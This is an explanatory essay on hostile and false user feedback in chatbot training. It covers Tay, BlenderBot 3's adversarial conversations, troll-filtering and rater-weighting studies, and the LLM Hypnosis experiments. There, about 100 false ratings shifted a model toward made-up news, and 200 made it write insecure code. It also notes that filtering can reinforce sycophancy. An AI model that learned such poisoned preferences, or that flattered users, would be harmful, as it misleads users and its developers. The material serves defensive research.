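Many of the worst posts by Microsoft's chatbot Tay were copied from users, according to The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft's AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016). If a user wrote "repeat after me", Tay copied whatever came next. A program can do this without learning anything, and the copied text need not affect what it tells anyone else. These posts therefore don't establish the headline's claim that users taught Tay to be racist, though Microsoft had said that Tay would get smarter the more people chatted with it.

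Some of Tay's offensive posts were not copies. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied that Gervais had learned totalitarianism from Hitler, "the inventor of atheism". The Future of Life Institute thought Tay had soon learned to say such things without prompting, but unprompted remarks could also have come from the public data Microsoft used to build it. Tay also contradicted itself within 15 hours, calling feminism a cult and saying that it loved feminism.

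Microsoft apologized for its offensive chatbot, Tay, and blamed a "critical oversight" (Vanian, 2016, *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*). It did not explain what the oversight was, so outsiders can't tell how much Tay's conversations changed the system. Tay is therefore weak evidence that users can attack a chatbot through training, though it is good evidence that people will attack a public chatbot.

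### Which hostile users affect training?

A user can insult a chatbot and still rate its replies honestly, and training on those ratings doesn't reward or penalise the insult. Rudeness matters more if a developer trains the model to imitate users, or infers ratings from the tone of their messages.

People who test a chatbot's limits can be useful, because developers can learn from their prompts where the model fails. But their feedback does harm when they praise the chatbot for complying with improper requests. Random ratings mostly add noise, while deliberately false ratings can create a systematic bias.

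Meta collected evidence on this question from BlenderBot 3, a chatbot it opened to adults in the United States in August 2022. Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) cited Tay in *BlenderBot 3* as an example of the risk from adversarial users. They planned to retrain the chatbot in large batches instead of updating it during conversations, which gives a developer time to filter the data.

Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) later analysed about 228,000 of these conversations in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*. They called a conversation adversarial if a safety classifier flagged more than 5% of its messages, and about a quarter of the conversations met that definition. Crowdworkers then judged a sample of the chatbot's messages without relying on the users' ratings.

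| User's rating of the chatbot's message | Judged good, standard conversations | Judged good, adversarial conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up | 91.7% | 80.9% |
| None | 84.8% | 76.6% |
| Thumbs-down, off topic | 38.8% | 35.6% |
| Thumbs-down, nonsensical | 54.4% | 48.2% |
| Thumbs-down, inappropriate | 44.0% | 50.0% |

Ratings from adversarial conversations still distinguished good messages from bad ones, though a thumbs-up was a less reliable sign of a good message than in other conversations. Xu and colleagues concluded that much of this feedback was probably genuine. A developer who discarded every rating from these conversations would lose useful data.

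When the team trained a small version of BlenderBot 3 to imitate the users' side of the conversations, however, the share of its replies that a reward model classed as good fell from about 83% to 79%. Training on the chatbot's side raised that share slightly, to 84%.

### Judging one label or a user's whole record

In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) tested ways to remove false feedback. They took messages that crowdworkers had labelled safe or unsafe, assigned about ten to each simulated user, and made half of the users trolls. They trained a classifier on 200 of these messages and tested it on 1,000 correctly labelled ones.

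To find false labels, the team trained a model on part of the data and used it to predict the labels in the rest. One filter removed every label that differed from the prediction. Another removed everything from users whose labels differed from the predictions more often than a set threshold, and then removed individual suspicious labels from everyone else. The table shows the classifier's error rate, which would be about 50% for random guessing.

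| What the trolls did | No filter | Filter on single labels | Filter on users and labels | All false labels removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed 80% of labels | 31% | 19% | 12% | 8% |
| Reversed 80% of labels, on difficult messages | 29% | 18% | 11% | 5% |
| Called everything safe | 21% | 20% | 10% | 6% |
| Called everything unsafe | 22% | 21% | 10% | 5% |
| Chose 80% of labels at random | 16% | 8% | 8% | 6% |
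| Sent only subtly unsafe messages and called them safe | 21% | 31% | 28% | 5% |
| No trolls | 4% | 5% | 5% | 4% |

Trolls who reversed labels did about twice as much damage as those who chose at random, partly because a random label is right half the time. Reversing 80% of the labels in half the dataset makes 40% of all labels wrong, while choosing those labels at random makes 20% wrong.

A user's past labels help identify trolls, who tend to give false labels repeatedly. Suppose the model's predictions differ from an honest user's labels 10% of the time and from a troll's 80% of the time. One difference could easily be an honest mistake. But among users with ten labels each, only about one honest user in 600 would have five or more differences, compared with over 99% of trolls. This advantage is lost when a user has labeled only one reply, which people can exploit by spreading false labels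 over many accounts.

Both filters failed against trolls who sent only unsafe messages and labelled them safe. The classifier performed worse with either filter than with none. The messages were hard to recognise as unsafe, and Ju and colleagues suggest that part of the problem was a lack of correctly labelled examples of the same kind. A model that has seen such messages only with the label "safe" learns to predict that label, so the false labels look normal. They considered this a realistic threat and left it for future research.

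Against trolls who reversed most of their labels, the best filter caught 83% of the false labels, but 46% of the labels it removed were correct. Losing these correct labels was worthwhile here because so many others were false. With no trolls in the data, filtering slightly increased the error rate.

The team also tried the approach on 527 messages from BlenderBot 3's real users. Considering a user's other messages made it easier to identify poor messages. But these users hadn't rated the messages, so the test concerned bad behaviour in conversation, not false ratings.

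### What if most users are trolls?

Ju and colleagues' filters compare each user with a model trained on all users' labels, so a large, consistent group of trolls can make honest users look suspicious. Ilagan (2023), in *Learning to love diligent trolls*, borrowed a different approach from the automated scoring of school essays, where graders vary in strictness. Several users label each message, and a statistical method called latent class analysis estimates each user's labeling habits by comparing the labels different users gave the same messages.

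Suppose 70% of messages are safe. Anna calls 91% of safe messages safe, but only 14% of unsafe ones. Ben tends to say the opposite of the truth, and calls 65% of safe messages unsafe but only 27% of unsafe ones. If Anna labels a new message safe and Ben labels it unsafe, then

odds that the message is safe = (0.7 / 0.3) × (0.91 / 0.14) × (0.65 / 0.27) ≈ 37

The message is therefore about 97% likely to be safe. Ben's false label raises this probability, because reliably wrong labels are as informative as reliably right ones.

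The analysis sorts messages into two groups but doesn't show which group is safe, because the same pattern of labels would arise if every honest user were a troll and every troll were honest. Ilagan resolves this by assuming that most of the chatbot's messages are safe, which means trusting the chatbot rather than the users. This assumption could fail in a small batch of unusually bad messages.

He tested the method on 200 messages and 50 simulated users, with five users labelling each message. When 90% of users were trolls who reversed 95% of their labels, it recovered the correct labels with high accuracy and always beat a majority vote. It was very inaccurate, and sometimes did worse than a majority vote, when the same share of trolls instead chose 95% of their labels at random. With only five honest users among 50, about 58% of messages would have no label from an honest user, and the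 method can't recover correct labels by reversing random ones.

The method needs little computation because it doesn't process the text of the messages. But each simulated user had to label about 20 messages, and the method can't use someone who always gives the same label. It also needs at least twice as many messages as users. Thumbs ratings in a chatbot app rarely meet these conditions, because usually only one person sees a reply. To get several people's ratings of the same reply, a company would have to show people's conversations to other users, and Ilagan acknowledges that this raises privacy concerns.

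### What can a hundred false ratings do?

The trolls in these studies mislabelled all kinds of messages, but a more careful attacker would concentrate on one subject. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether someone who could only write prompts and rate the replies could change what a model treats as true. They simulated the ratings and used KTO to train Zephyr, an open model with seven billion parameters.

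In one test, the false ratings supported made-up financial news. Before training, the model chose the false headline over the true answer in 34% of two-option questions. With 100 false ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model chose the false headline 73% of the time. About 100 false ratings were enough for a statistically significant increase. The model's score on a short test of general knowledge stayed about the same, so a developer who checked only that score would not have noticed the change.

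The ordinary ratings came from a general collection and mostly concerned other subjects, so they did little to dilute the false ones. Suppose 90% of honest raters prefer a true answer to a false one. If 10,000 of them have compared those two answers, adding 100 false ratings lowers the true answer's share from 90% to 89%. If only 20 have, it lowers the share to 15%. Vote manipulation on public comparison sites is different because the attacker has to outweigh votes about the same models.

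The attack had much less effect when the model had to answer in its own words, as chatbots usually do. In the tests with invented creatures and false news, the model went back to its original answers even when 2,000 of 5,000 ratings were false. In a preliminary test with 5,000 false ratings out of 10,000, it gave the false answer 16% of the time. Invented facts also had a limited effect on two-option questions. For one invented creature, the model went from choosing the false answer 5% of the time to choosing it between 51% (about what guessing would produce) and 65% of the time, depending on the version of the attack.

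Insecure code was an exception. With 200 false ratings among 2,000, the model wrote code with a particular security flaw in 60% of open-ended tasks. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it's easier to make a model prefer something it can already do than to teach it a new fact. A false rating campaign may therefore be more dangerous when it promotes a bad habit than an invented claim.

The training method also mattered. With DPO, the attack affected about 11% of multiple-choice answers and 5% of open-ended ones. This effect is clearly smaller than with KTO, although Hillel and colleagues call the two comparable. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) cites a proof that an attacker may need many false preferences to mislead training on a fixed dataset.

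Hillel and colleagues experimented mainly on models with seven billion parameters, and not on any commercial chatbot. Companies may limit how many ratings they use from one account, remove suspicious prompts or combine ratings with other rewards, but the experiment included none of these defences. It shows that honest ratings on other subjects are a poor defence, but not that 100 ratings would change ChatGPT or Claude. The researchers say they contacted major providers about the problem.

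### What do companies filter?

To filter hostile feedback for BlenderBot 3x, the successor to BlenderBot 3, Xu and colleagues removed users whose ratings differed too often from a model's predictions. This raised the accuracy of a reward model trained on user ratings from 80.7% to 82.0%. Paying crowdworkers for reliable labels helped much more. A reward model trained on about 23,000 of their judgements reached 88.8%, and one trained on both sources reached 89.2%.

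Meta left its later heart-reaction data largely unfiltered. Chatbot companies' consumer terms barely cover filtering, so an outsider can't tell whether it would stop a coordinated campaign.

Several recent proposals weight raters instead of removing them. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates how reliable each annotator is and uses this to set how strongly each judgement changes the model. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) also learns to reverse the judgements of people who are consistently wrong, much as Ilagan did. This method worked when most raters were reliable, but it was tested on simulated robots and other control tasks, not chatbots. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* instead designs the training to withstand a limited number of reversed labels, whoever supplied them.

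Weighting raters requires knowing which ratings came from the same person. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* warns that its estimates may be less precise for a dataset without annotator IDs. Keeping IDs can conflict with privacy. Anthropic, for example, removes the link to a user's ID before it trains on feedback. A company could filter the feedback before removing the link, or replace the ID with a random code, but a code would still let the company connect one person's conversations to each other.

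### When a filter removes dissent

A filter for unusual ratings can also remove honest raters who disagree with the majority. Suppose a chatbot answers questions about Nigerian tenancy law with British rules, and most raters don't notice. A Nigerian lawyer rates ten replies, marks four as wrong because they use British rules, and agrees with the majority about the other six. A filter that removes anyone who disagrees with the majority more than 30% of the time would discard all ten ratings, including the only accurate ones about Nigerian law.

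The same problem can strengthen sycophancy. If most ratings favour flattery, the model used for filtering will predict that users prefer flattering replies. Users who consistently choose frank replies will then look like trolls, and removing them makes the remaining data more one-sided.

*Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested filters that score raters on how well their answers match everyone else's. It used two datasets in which earlier researchers had identified spammers through several quality checks. In one, 123 people had judged harmful language, and in the other, 207 crowdworkers had answered questions about their work. The filters often removed genuine raters who disagreed with the others instead of spammers.

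Removing the lowest-scoring 2% to 4% of raters worked best. With every filter, removing more than about 5% moved the average answer further from the genuine raters' average, even though 15% to 19% of raters were spammers. Most spammers' answers looked like anyone else's. Those who stood out tended to give the same answer every time, while the filters were better at finding people who answered at random. These spammers were paid raters trying to finish quickly, so people who deliberately attack a chatbot may behave differently.

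Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many judgements don't express a real opinion, which supports stricter filtering. When they removed highly inconsistent annotators, the majority's view of whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. If those annotators had no settled view, the filtered result is more meaningful. But a developer who applies a filter that changes nearly a fifth of the verdicts is choosing whose values the model learns, and can't treat it as routine cleaning.

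Testing raters for inconsistency is different from testing them for disagreement, because someone can hold an unpopular opinion consistently. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) uses this difference to separate dissent from spam. It estimates a separate correct answer for each group of raters, so it compares people with others from a similar background. In simulations with a 20% minority, its estimates of each rater's reliability correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for an older method that assumed one correct answer for everybody.

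The method becomes less accurate when few people from the minority have rated an item. It also requires data on which group each person belongs to, which chatbot companies may not have and users may not want them to collect. The researchers suggest that a developer could instead group people by how they rate, but a coordinated group of trolls could then look like a minority with a shared opinion, and the method would protect their ratings too.

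Even a deliberately false rating can express a real preference. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that people can benefit from misreporting their preferences when training combines their choices by Borda count. In the earlier example with three replies, the agreeable one scored highest although 55% of users liked the candid one best. If those 55% falsely claimed to prefer the badly written reply to the agreeable one, the agreeable reply's average would fall from 72.5% to 45%. The candid reply would then win with 55%, so the false feedback would produce the result that most users wanted.

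A company can avoid some of these judgements by looking at how ratings arrive instead of what opinions they express. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) proposes watching for accounts that submit ratings unusually fast or at fixed intervals, which suggests a script. It also recommends checking for sudden changes, such as a 400% rise in five-star ratings for one tool from a single region. A sudden change can be innocent, as when thousands of people complain about a bad update on the same day, so a person would still have to read some of the conversations. An attacker who needs only 100 ratings could also avoid suspicious timing by submitting them by hand over several weeks.
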